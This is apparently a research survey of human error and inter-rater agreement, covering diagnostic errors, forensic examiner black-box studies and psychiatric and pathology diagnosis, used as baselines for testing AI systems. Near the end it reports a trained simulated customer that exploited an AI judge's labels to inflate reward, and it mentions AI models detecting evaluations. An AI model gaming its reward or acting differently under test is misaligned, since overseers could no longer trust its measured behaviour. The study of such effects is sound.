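
In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (Frey, Braun and colleagues, 2023), 24 physicians completed 111 cases on an online platform and got 52 wrong (47%).

Frey and colleagues designed their study to produce as many errors as possible for analysis. They wrote ten cases about hormonal diseases, tried them out on four physicians and kept the five that produced the most errors. Three of the five diseases are very rare. They excluded endocrinologists because specialists in hormonal diseases would probably make fewer mistakes. The participants knew only that the cases came from internal medicine, and the instructions suggested spending about half an hour in total on the five cases.

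The error rate ranged from 33% for Addison's disease to 73% for ectopic Cushing's syndrome, an excess of the hormone cortisol caused by a tumour, in this case in the lung. Many physicians recognized Cushing's syndrome but not its source. Frey and colleagues point out that in practice a family doctor would send such a patient to an endocrinologist, who would usually find the source. A wrong answer on the test might therefore have done no harm in a clinic.

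The physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both when they were right and when they were wrong. If this holds more generally, asking doctors how sure they are would not help decide which diagnoses to check. The study may exaggerate the effect, though, because its cases were picked for having misled other physicians.

A model that got 30% of these cases wrong would have beaten these physicians at hard problems outside their specialty. To find out whether it was better than the endocrinologists who would normally see these patients, someone would have to test them on the same cases.

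### Errors and changed diagnoses

A diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake. An emergency doctor has a few hours, while colleagues on the ward have days, more test results and the chance to see whether the treatment works. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, therefore call a change in diagnosis between the emergency department and discharge a "diagnostic discrepancy". The term doesn't imply that the doctor made a mistake, whereas "diagnostic error" usually does.

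Ackfeld and colleagues followed 515 patients at a hospital in Fribourg, Switzerland, and found a discrepancy between the emergency and discharge diagnoses in 52 (10.1%). In half of these the emergency diagnosis was wrong, and in the other half the doctors had missed the right one or reached it late. An error produces no discrepancy if the ward repeats it, for example when both the emergency doctor and the ward mistake a clot for pneumonia. Ackfeld and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the discharge diagnosis is not a validated gold standard.

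The Swiss researchers' count of "discrepancies" is still closer to a count of errors than the name suggests, because they treated a diagnosis as correct if the emergency department could not reasonably have identified the disease. Fujimori and colleagues made no such allowance at a Japanese community hospital. They counted a case as an error if the diagnosis changed between admission and discharge, or if there was no diagnosis, so their errors include changes that the Swiss researchers would not have counted as discrepancies. They found errors in 121 of 924 patients (13.1%), after leaving out patients whose diagnosis was clear during the consultation, which removed easy cases from the denominator.

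The Fribourg doctors were not typical physicians either. The residents' average age was under 28, and five of the 44 supplied half of the cases, though all of them discussed cases with a senior physician. The odds of a discrepancy were about 70% lower when a specialist had been involved. Specialists may have seen different kinds of patients, but the gap is a reason to ask which doctors a human baseline comes from.

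Ackfeld and colleagues report that published error rates for emergency departments range from 5.7% to 50%, and reach 64% for patients with non-specific complaints. A US government report suggested that emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that this number was extrapolated from four small studies, all from outside the United States.

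### How far reviewers can be trusted

Most of these rates depend on clinicians judging from a file whether another clinician made an error, and reviewers often disagree. In the English study, at least one of the two GPs flagged 207 consultations when working alone, but both flagged only 35 of them. The same files could have produced an error rate of 1.7% if both reviewers had to flag a case independently, 4.3% after discussion, or 10.0% if either reviewer's flag was enough. Practice did not obviously help, since agreement on which cases contained an error fell from 19.8% in the first half of the sessions to 13.2% in the second, though the numbers were small.

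The overall kappa of 0.63 in that study mostly reflects agreement about consultations where nothing had gone wrong. Kappa was 0.43 in the Swiss inpatient study, where the two reviewers independently agreed on an error in only 18 of 347 patients (5.2%). Nearly all the rest of the 15% came from cases that they and senior colleagues settled by discussion.

Marx and colleagues used the revised Safer Dx instrument, a questionnaire that researchers developed to make such reviews more consistent. The reviewer rates 12 statements about the diagnostic process and then rates, from 1 to 7, whether there was a missed opportunity. Marx and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as an error. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* explains that the 12 statements are not scored and only inform the final rating. That rating is therefore still one person's judgment, though a more careful one.

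*Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) tested the instrument's original version on 389 primary care records that other reviewers had already classified. A physician who did not know the earlier verdicts found 71% of the errors and cleared 90% of the error-free records, agreeing with the earlier verdicts on 84% of records overall.

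That sounds good, but a third of those records contained errors. Suppose the same reviewer reads 1,000 files, of which 50 contain an error:

- The reviewer finds 0.71 × 50 ≈ 36 of the real errors.
- The reviewer also flags 0.10 × 950 = 95 files that contain none.

The reported error rate would be about 13% when the true rate is 5%, and almost three-quarters of the reported errors would be false alarms. Having reviewers discuss flagged cases should remove many of these. The calculation also assumes that the earlier verdicts were correct, which is doubtful. A second physician who reviewed 30 of the records agreed with the earlier verdict in 22.

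Hindsight is also a problem, because reviewers usually know the outcome. A slightly fast pulse looks like a warning to a reviewer who knows the patient had a clot. Marx and colleagues had reviewers read each file in chronological order, starting with what doctors knew at admission, which probably helps. Dalal and colleagues had reviewers look up to 90 days ahead when a case was unclear. This helps establish what the patient had, but makes it harder to judge fairly what the doctor should have seen.

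The safest way to compare a doctor with a model would be to have the same reviewers judge both diagnoses without knowing which was which. The reviewers would still make mistakes, but they would have less opportunity to judge one side more harshly.

### Choosing a rate for a comparison

| Patients or cases | What counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care (Singh and colleagues) | Missed opportunity | Visit | about 2.4% |
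| Same data | Missed opportunity | Patient, per year | 6.3% |
| US patients with lung cancer (same paper) | Late follow-up of a warning sign | Patient with the disease | 21.6% |
| English general practice (Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues) | Missed opportunity, including possible ones | Consultation | 4.3% |
| Boston general medicine (Dalal and colleagues) | Harmful error | Admission | 7.2% |
| Swiss internal medicine (Marx and colleagues) | Missed opportunity | Patient's first admission of the year | 15% |
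| US patients who died or moved to intensive care (Auerbach and colleagues) | Missed or delayed diagnosis | Patient | 23.0% |
| Swiss emergency patients admitted to a ward (Ackfeld and colleagues) | Avoidable change of diagnosis | Patient | 10.1% |
| Japanese emergency patients (Fujimori and colleagues) | Any change, or no diagnosis | Patient | 13.1% |
| Autopsies (Shojania and colleagues) | Missed diagnosis involving the cause of death | Autopsy | 23.5% (median) |
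| Five hard cases online (Frey and colleagues) | Answer differs from the known diagnosis | Completed case | 47% |

Averaging these rows would not give a general error rate for physicians, because they count different events in different people. A hospital or developer needs a human baseline that matches the job the AI system will do. For a system that advises GPs during consultations, the English 4.3% is the closest baseline, or about 8% if the system will be used only when there is something new to diagnose. For a system that monitors patients on a medical ward, the Swiss 15% is a better guide if the patients are similarly old and ill. The 47% applies only to those five cases and that kind of physician.

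Even the right row contains little information about false positives, because most of these researchers looked for diseases that doctors had missed or found late. A system that suspected cancer in every tired patient could score very well on such a measure while sending many healthy people for scans and biopsies.

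## Error and variability among forensic examiners

Researchers who test forensic examiners can know the right answer for certain, because they can collect the fingerprints or fire the guns themselves, whereas researchers who study diagnostic error usually have to work it out from a patient's file. Forensic researchers can therefore measure false positives as well as false negatives, which most of the medical studies did not. Like diagnostic error rates, the results can't give a value for *h*, but they are an obvious human baseline for an AI system that decides whether two things match.

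### The black-box design

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, left unintentionally at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a clearer print from a known person. Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. Both rely on trained judgment rather than a numerical threshold.

In a black-box study, researchers give examiners pairs of samples whose true source only the researchers know, then compare the examiners' conclusions with the truth. The study is called black-box because the researchers record only the samples and the conclusions, and ignore the examiners' reasoning.

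An examiner can conclude that two samples share a source (an identification), that they don't (an exclusion, which firearms examiners call an elimination) or that the comparison is inconclusive. A fingerprint examiner can also reject a latent print as having "no value" before seeing the exemplar, the known print it would be compared with. An identification is a false positive if the samples came from different sources, and an exclusion is a false negative if they came from the same source.

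### Fingerprints

The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the first large fingerprint study in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each from a pool of 744. To make the non-matches difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) gives the study's false positive rate as 0.1% and its false negative rate as 7.5%. Five examiners made the six false positives, all on different pairs, while 85% of examiners made at least one false negative. This imbalance makes sense if examiners fear sending an innocent person to prison more than letting a guilty one go.

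About seven months later, Ulery and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs each, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. They repeated none of the four false positives included in the retest, but they repeated 68 of the 226 false negatives (30%).

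The long gap between tests explains little of this inconsistency. When examiners judged whether a latent print was good enough to support an identification, they repeated their earlier answer 92.2% of the time within days and 89.7% after months. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases, where examiners must answer yes or no to a question of degree. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) add that each examiner has an implicit threshold, so two examiners who see the same features can reach different conclusions.

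Examiners could partly tell which of their decisions were unreliable. They repeated 92% of the identifications they rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they rated as difficult. In contrast, the physicians Frey and colleagues tested were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A laboratory could use difficulty ratings to choose which identifications to check, though the ratings did not predict which false negatives an examiner would repeat.

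Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. They used a more recent FBI database, which can return non-matches that look even more like the latent print because it is larger. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report the number of responses of each kind and note that the examiners did not know that only a fifth of their pairs were true matches.

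| Examiner's response | True matches (2,830 responses) | Non-matches (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false positives) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false negatives) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had led to more false identifications. One examiner made most of the false identifications. Second examiners reproduced none of them, but they did reproduce 15% of the wrong exclusions.

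Few examiners in the study had a false-positive rate near the overall 0.2%. That rate amounts to around 20 errors. One examiner made more than half of them, and so must have wrongly identified more than one in ten of the roughly 80 non-matches assigned to each person. Without that examiner, the rate would be about 0.1% or lower.

### One set of answers, several error rates

Suppose examiners receive 1,000 true matches and respond at the 2025 rates. They make 626 identifications and 42 wrong exclusions, call 175 pairs inconclusive and reject 158 latent prints as having no value. (The numbers add up to 1,001 because of rounding.) The false negative rate could be any of the following:

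- 42 of 1,000 responses, or 4.2%
- 42 of 843 comparisons, leaving out the prints of no value, or 5.0%
- 42 of 668 definite conclusions, or about 6.3%

Examiners did not identify 37.4% of the true matches. A detective might care most about this figure, although some of those prints were probably too poor for anyone to identify.

The 7.5% from 2011 leaves out prints of no value, so the comparable figure from 2025 is 5.0%, not 4.2%. The chance that a particular exclusion is wrong also depends on how common true matches are, so none of these rates measures it. In the 2025 study, about 1.5% of exclusions were wrong, but with the same examiners it would have been about 5.7% if half of the pairs had been true matches.

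The same choice of denominator arises when an AI model refuses a task or asks a person for help. A model that had to give a definite answer on every pair and wrongly excluded 5% of true matches would look worse than the examiners if their rate of wrong exclusions is taken as 4.2%, and better if it is taken as 6.3%. It would also have identified 95% of the true matches, compared with the examiners' 62.6%. But it might have made far more false identifications, because it had to judge even the smudged prints on which a careful examiner would have reached no conclusion.

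A payments agent could likewise get a very low error rate by asking a manager about every slightly unusual invoice, but the manager would then be doing much of the work. Testers should therefore report both how often the agent hands over a case and how often it errs on the cases it decides. They also need to know which cases it should have handed over, because counting every handover as a failure would penalize obedience in tests like *Unfinished-Bench*.

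### Firearms

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) tested 173 examiners from 41 US states on 8,640 comparisons, split evenly between bullets and cartridge cases. In each comparison, an examiner received one item of unknown origin and two from a known gun. About a third were true matches. The researchers made the test hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass, and many guns with consecutively made parts, which can leave similar marks.

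| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (95% confidence interval) | 0.656% (0.305% to 1.42%) | 0.933% (0.548% to 1.57%) |
| False negative rate (95% confidence interval) | 2.87% (1.89% to 4.26%) | 1.87% (1.16% to 2.99%) |
| Inconclusive answers on true matches | 20.5% | 23.9% |
| Inconclusive answers on non-matches | 65.5% | 50.6% |

Each error rate in the table is an estimated average of examiners' individual error probabilities, which Monson and colleagues assumed follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). These estimates can differ from simple proportions, such as the 0.70% of non-matching bullets (20 of 2,842) that examiners wrongly identified as matches. The usual method of calculating a confidence interval assumes that all examiners are equally error-prone, which the data contradicted.

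The false positive rate for bullets is low partly because examiners often reached no definite conclusion. They correctly eliminated only 33.8% of the non-matching bullets. Of their 981 definite conclusions on those bullets, 20 were wrong identifications, an error rate of 2.0%, which is about three times the published rate.

Some of this reluctance came from laboratory policy. Firearms examiners distinguish class characteristics, such as caliber, which all guns of a model share, from individual characteristics, the fine marks that they attribute to a single gun. Seven percent of the examiners worked in laboratories that do not allow eliminations based on individual characteristics alone. Examiners also seem to have interpreted the written scale of conclusions differently. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) cites a finding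 that examiners based about a third of their cartridge-case eliminations on class characteristics, even though the study was supposed to contain only pairs whose class characteristics matched.

As with fingerprints, a few people made many of the errors. Thirteen of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors, and the worst performer on non-matching bullets wrongly called four of 18 a match. About 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets, but about 70% would have made none even if the 61 bullet errors had fallen at random, because most examiners did only 15 or 30 bullet comparisons. The errors do cluster, but many examiners with clean records may not have done enough comparisons to make a mistake.

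Noblis and NIST, the US standards institute, ran another study in which 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons of more varied bullets, some of them damaged. They then asked the Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mostly of firearms examiners, to consider what the results meant for casework. The group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) notes that two examiners made more than half of the wrong identifications and three made nearly half of the wrong exclusions. Most of the examiners who made no errors reached fewer correct conclusions than average. A laboratory that ranked its staff by errors alone would therefore tend to reward examiners who seldom reach a definite conclusion.

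Almost all the wrong exclusions occurred when examiners compared different types of bullet from the same gun. Bullets from one Glock model also produced far more inconclusive answers than bullets from the other guns. The working group therefore warns strongly against quoting a single overall error rate, since a different mix of guns and bullets would have produced a different one. This warning is especially credible because it comes largely from within the profession, which might be expected to welcome a low headline figure.

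The group also recommends that a second examiner verify every conclusion. Only 39% of participants said their laboratories always required this. In the study, no second examiner repeated a wrong identification, so independent checks would probably catch most of these errors, but they would help less if examiners tend to make the same mistakes.

### How to score an inconclusive answer

The error rates published in the 2011 fingerprint study and by Monson and colleagues include inconclusive answers in the denominator but never count them as errors, which has the same effect as marking them correct. Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source and so cannot be wrong about it. A damaged bullet may also carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and an examiner who says so avoids a possible false identification.

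Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark (*Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026) that a student who answered "inconclusive" in an exam would not get the mark. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) recommends calculating error rates twice, first counting every inconclusive answer as an identification and then counting each one as an elimination. The US Food and Drug Administration suggests the same procedure for medical tests. For the cartridge cases in the study by Monson and colleagues, the false positive rate is 51.4% when inconclusive answers count as identifications and 0.92% when they count as eliminations. The corresponding false negative rates are 1.76% and 25.6%.

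These are bounds rather than estimates, and Cuellar does not say that the true false positive rate is near 50%. Luby and Kadane made similar calculations for the 2011 fingerprint study and for the bullet comparisons of Monson and colleagues.

| Inconclusive answers count as | Fingerprints: false positives | Fingerprints: false negatives | Bullets: false positives | Bullets: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
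| Correct | 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Neither (left out) | 0.2% | 14.2% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Wrong | 21% | 55% | 58% | 25% |

The bullet columns cover only examiners who made at least one elimination based on individual characteristics. All four columns leave out samples that examiners judged unsuitable for comparison.

Luby and Kadane think that none of the three rows is right, because an inconclusive answer may be due to the examiner or to the sample. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six always decide, the examiners are responsible. If all eight give up on the same item and decide on the rest, the item is. To separate the two, Luby and Kadane measure how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between items, and calculate

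*r* = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items).

They then count the fraction *r* of the inconclusive answers as failures. For true fingerprint matches, *r* is 0.065. Inconclusive answers make up 47.3% of the comparisons and wrong exclusions 7.5%, so the failure rate is

0.075 + 0.065 × 0.473 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

For non-matching bullets, *r* is 0.74 among the examiners in the table. Adjusting for the different items each examiner saw raises *r* to 0.87 and gives a failure rate of 50.7%. So firearms examiners differ much more than fingerprint examiners in how readily they decide, at least in these two studies.

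This is better than treating all inconclusive answers alike, but it does not show who is at fault. If half the examiners are rightly cautious and the other half reckless, *r* will be high, and the method will count many of the cautious examiners' answers as failures. If all the examiners are equally timid, *r* will be close to zero.

Luby and Kadane also find a false positive rate of 0.1% too low to believe. They point out that people fail about 7% of image-based CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and that radiologists' error rate is often estimated at 2% to 4%. I don't think these comparisons are strong evidence, because someone solving a CAPTCHA has little at stake and cannot answer "inconclusive". The 2025 fingerprint study also found a false positive rate of only 0.2%.

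An inconclusive answer can itself be evidence, but it favors a non-match in firearms comparisons and a match in fingerprint comparisons. A jury that hears only the word "inconclusive" can't know this. In the firearms study, inconclusive answers were about three times as common on non-matching bullets as on matching ones. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, found a similar tendency and concluded that an inconclusive answer slightly favors innocence. In the 2011 fingerprint study, examiners failed to reach a conclusion 2.2 times as often on true matches as on non-matches.

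### Volunteers and missing answers

Most examiners in these studies volunteered, and better or more conscientious examiners may be more likely to volunteer. Of the 256 people who expressed interest in the study by Monson and colleagues, 173 took part. Monson and colleagues fairly reply that there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers perform better, but there is equally little basis for assuming that they perform the same.

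Participants also leave many comparisons unfinished. According to Cuellar and colleagues, more than 30% of the data in the firearms study is missing. If examiners tend to skip the pairs they would have got wrong, the published error rate is too low.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2023) tried to estimate the effect of missing answers on error rates, using a palm print study. The study's 226 active participants should have made 4,972 comparisons of non-matching prints, but only 2,560 produced a usable response. Eight examiners made 12 false identifications, and the study reported a false positive rate of 0.4%. Khan and Carriquiry fitted a model in which the chance of a missing answer depends on whether the answer would have been wrong. The estimated error rate rose to at least 8.4%, and to more than 28% when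 they also treated inconclusive answers as missing.

The higher figures depend heavily on the model, since nobody observed the missing answers. Khan and Carriquiry also had to count prints of no value as missing, so the model partly estimates how examiners would have done on prints they had good reason to reject. They present their models as only a starting point, and blame the lack of anything better on the researchers' reluctance to release data. Still, the result shows that 0.4% could be far too low.

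Monson and colleagues checked whether withdrawals had biased their results by comparing the accuracy of examiners who withdrew early with that of examiners who stayed. They found no significant difference, but the check covered only 10 false positives and 33 false negatives, so it could easily have missed a real one. It also could not measure accuracy on the comparisons that the people who withdrew never made, and some volunteers had left before examining anything, once they realized how much work was involved.

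### When examiners know it is a test

The examiners in all the studies so far knew they were taking part in research. Like AI models that detect an evaluation, they may have behaved differently, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Monson and colleagues suggest that opposing effects cancel out. Examiners might take extra care in a study, but they also work without the second reviews that catch errors in casework, and they know that nobody will go to prison if they are wrong. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that the two effects are similar in size.

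The Houston Forensic Science Center tested its firearms examiners by slipping mock cases into their ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 such cases, which involved 570 determinations. No results were unsatisfactory, but examiners reached an inconclusive result in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Even if the determinations had been independent, which they were not, zero errors in 570 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.5%.

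The examiners sometimes recognized that a case was a test. According to Undark, one noticed that a gun smelled too old for the story that came with it. Examiners won a gift card for correctly reporting a test and paid the director a dollar for wrongly suspecting a real case. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), a study led by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, found that examiners who recognized a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" than those who didn't.

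If the same thing happens in black-box studies, examiners may be avoiding difficult pairs that they would decide in casework, and the studies would understate how often they go wrong in court. The evidence is thin, because only three of 11 examiners recognized the tests. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director, doubts that the results generalize to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country. The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation after complaints about it. Todd Weller, a firearms examiner who served on the bullet working group, told Undark that one laboratory's blind tests were not comparable with national studies.

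### Whether anyone knows the firearms error rate

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination and concluded that error rates "remain unknown". Besides the problems with volunteers, missing answers and inconclusive answers, they object that the studies used too few guns and did not choose them to represent the guns used in crimes. Some guns leave much clearer marks than others, but the published confidence intervals do not account for this variation. When they accounted for it in the cartridge-case data of Monson and colleagues, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate rose from the published 1.57% to at least 18%.

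Monson and colleagues would answer that their test was harder than most casework, so their rates may be closer to an upper limit. They did choose difficult guns and ammunition, but they used no corroded guns and few bullets like those police dig out of walls. Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, question whether a study with some of these flaws should be dismissed outright, and suggest ways for later studies to build on earlier ones.

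I think Cuellar and colleagues are right that no one can put a reliable number on the error rate in casework. The studies still contain useful information, such as the large differences between examiners and the frequency of inconclusive answers. A developer could give an AI system the same pairs as the examiners and let it answer "inconclusive". An odd choice of guns would affect both the system's results and the examiners', though not necessarily to the same degree. But the comparison would still be with volunteers who knew they were being tested and had no colleague to check their work.

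## Agreement between experts, and what it limits

Researchers can check a firearms examiner's answers if they fired the test bullets themselves and know which gun each came from. They have no such answer key for whether a patient has major depression, whether a research paper deserves a place at a conference or how long a burglar should spend in prison. In these fields, they usually put the same question to two or more experts independently and report how often the experts agree.

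If two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because both accept papers according to how many references they contain.

Tests of AI agents have the same problem whenever someone has to judge whether an agent broke a rule, because the deviation rate then depends partly on who judges. A program can check whether a payment had two signatures, but it is harder to check whether an agent verified enough before doing something destructive, so people or other models read the agent's log and decide.

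### Cohen's kappa and rare violations

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offering AI agents deposit money, which users receive if an agent breaks a stated rule. To test their system for detecting violations, they needed to know which runs contained one. Three models from different developers labeled every run, and the majority label counted. Two people then labeled a random sample and settled their differences by discussion. The results for 30 runs of simulated office work were as follows.

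| | Committee of models: violation | Committee of models: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: violation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| People: no violation | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The people judged that the agents broke a rule in 17% of these runs, and the committee judged that they did in 10%. The two sides agreed on 24 of the 30 runs (80%), but they both found a violation in only one.

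The formula for Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what they would get if each side marked the same number of violations as before but scattered them at random. Both would then mark a given run as a violation with probability 5/30 × 3/30 ≈ 0.017, and both would mark it as clean with probability 25/30 × 27/30 = 0.75. Chance agreement is therefore 0.767, and

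kappa = (0.80 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767) ≈ 0.14.

Kappa is low because violations are rare. When most runs are clean, two raters will agree on most of them almost regardless of how they decide. A committee that called every run clean would have agreed with the people on 25 of 30 runs, one more than the real committee did, but its kappa would be zero. If the committee and the people had each marked half of the runs as violations and still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.60.

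The same thing happens in medicine. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* compares the diagnoses people received when they took the same interview twice. For social anxiety disorder, the two interviews agreed for 80.0% of people, and kappa was 0.29. For anxiety disorders as a group, which were more common, they agreed for slightly fewer people, 78.3%, but kappa was higher, at 0.55.

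With rare events, kappa also depends on very few cases. If one of the committee's two other violations had been a run that the people also marked, kappa would have been 0.43 instead of 0.14. So a kappa from 30 runs with five violations is a very rough estimate, and it is better to look at the table itself.

The people's labels can be wrong too. Before their discussion, the two annotators had disagreed on three of the 30 runs (kappa 0.52). Hua and colleagues used the committee's labels as ground truth for the rest of their evaluation, which led to at least one odd result. The agent had to change strategy after more than three identical requests, and in one run it reread a document several times. The detection system flagged the run and the people also considered it a violation, but the committee did not, so the flag counted as a false alarm.

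This hardly affects the paper's main results, because only eight of the 709 runs with violations came from the office tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, the committee agreed with the people on 27 of 30 runs. But each set of labels gives a different deviation rate for the office agent.

### A consistent but inaccurate judge

Kappa can be high even when violations are rare. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its employer's rules. Two annotators labeled 208 cases involving four of the rules, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before booking. Only about a fifth of the cases were violations, but the annotators disagreed on just one case, and kappa was 0.985. The rules were clear enough for two people to apply them the same way. It probably helped that both annotators had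 co-written the paper and had presumably discussed what the rules meant.

An AI judge that labeled the same cases did very badly:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| AI judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge agreed with the people on 39.6% of the 207 cases where the people had given the same answer. Chance agreement was 34.1%, so kappa was only 0.084. The low kappa has little to do with violations being rare, since the judge saw them in 77% of cases and the people in 20%. A tester who relied on the judge would have reported a deviation rate almost four times the people's.

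When Mishra and colleagues had the judge label 50 conversations repeatedly, it gave the same label more than 90% of the time, even though it was inaccurate. Testers often rerun an AI judge to see whether it is stable, but this would not have revealed the inaccuracy.

The judge's labels also fed into the training reward, and one version of the simulated customer learned to exploit them. The judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked the agent's actions confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues then rescored all their results with programs instead of the judge. The best simulated customers had provoked violations of 60% of the rules under the original scoring and 55% under the new one, and the ranking of methods did not change.

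### Breast biopsies

Breast tissue varies continuously from harmless to malignant, but pathologists have to divide it into categories. Doctors usually treat a pathologist's reading of a biopsy as final. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240. Three internationally recognized specialists had already read all the slides independently and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

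The four possible diagnoses were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

| Reference diagnosis | Share of slides | Pathologists' readings that matched it | Specialists' first readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 30% | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 30% | 48% | 80% |
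| DCIS | 30% | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 96% | 97% |
| All slides | 100% | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The specialists had an advantage because they wrote the reference diagnoses. Before they met, all three had agreed on only 75% of the slides. Elmore and colleagues add that there is no evidence that the specialists' classifications predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. The 75.3% therefore measures agreement with the panel, and the pathologists' accuracy could be higher or lower. A system trained to imitate the panel could beat most pathologists on this test without being any better for patients.

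The overall figure also depends on the choice of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test but accounts for only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. If it had made up 10%, with the other categories in the same proportions to one another, the pathologists would have matched the reference about 83% of the time. They also saw only one slide per patient and could not ask for further tests or a second opinion, though they could at work.

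Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed about six months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but only 53% of atypia cases. Much of the disagreement about atypia may therefore arise because individual pathologists are unsure where the boundary lies, rather than because each has a different fixed rule.

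Pathologists agree almost completely on some questions but less on others. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, pathologists evaluated 405 breast tumours. Pairs of readings agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, but 74.8% on its grade, a measure of how abnormal it looks.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists diagnose most disorders from what patients say and do, with no slide to re-examine, using criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on tests of the manual's fifth edition, describes reliability as the first test of whether a diagnosis is valid. If two psychiatrists can't agree on who has a disorder, they can hardly find out what causes it or which drugs help.

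*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports on trials at 11 academic centers. Two clinicians, chosen at random, interviewed each patient separately in their usual way without knowing about earlier diagnoses. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, the interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, so a few disagreements may reflect real changes in the patient. The trials produced usable results for 23 diagnoses. Some of those for adults were:

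| Diagnosis | Kappa | The researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | Very good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | −0.004 | Unacceptable |

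At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 42% of patients, with a kappa of 0.69, and major depression in 36%, with a kappa of 0.25. These figures imply that two clinicians agreed about PTSD for roughly 85% of patients and about depression for roughly 65%. When one clinician diagnosed depression, the chance that the other did too was only about 52%.

The researchers suggest that this partly reflects how clinicians deal with patients who have several problems. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the rest, though both had noticed the same symptoms. An AI system that followed either convention would look wrong to graders who followed the other.

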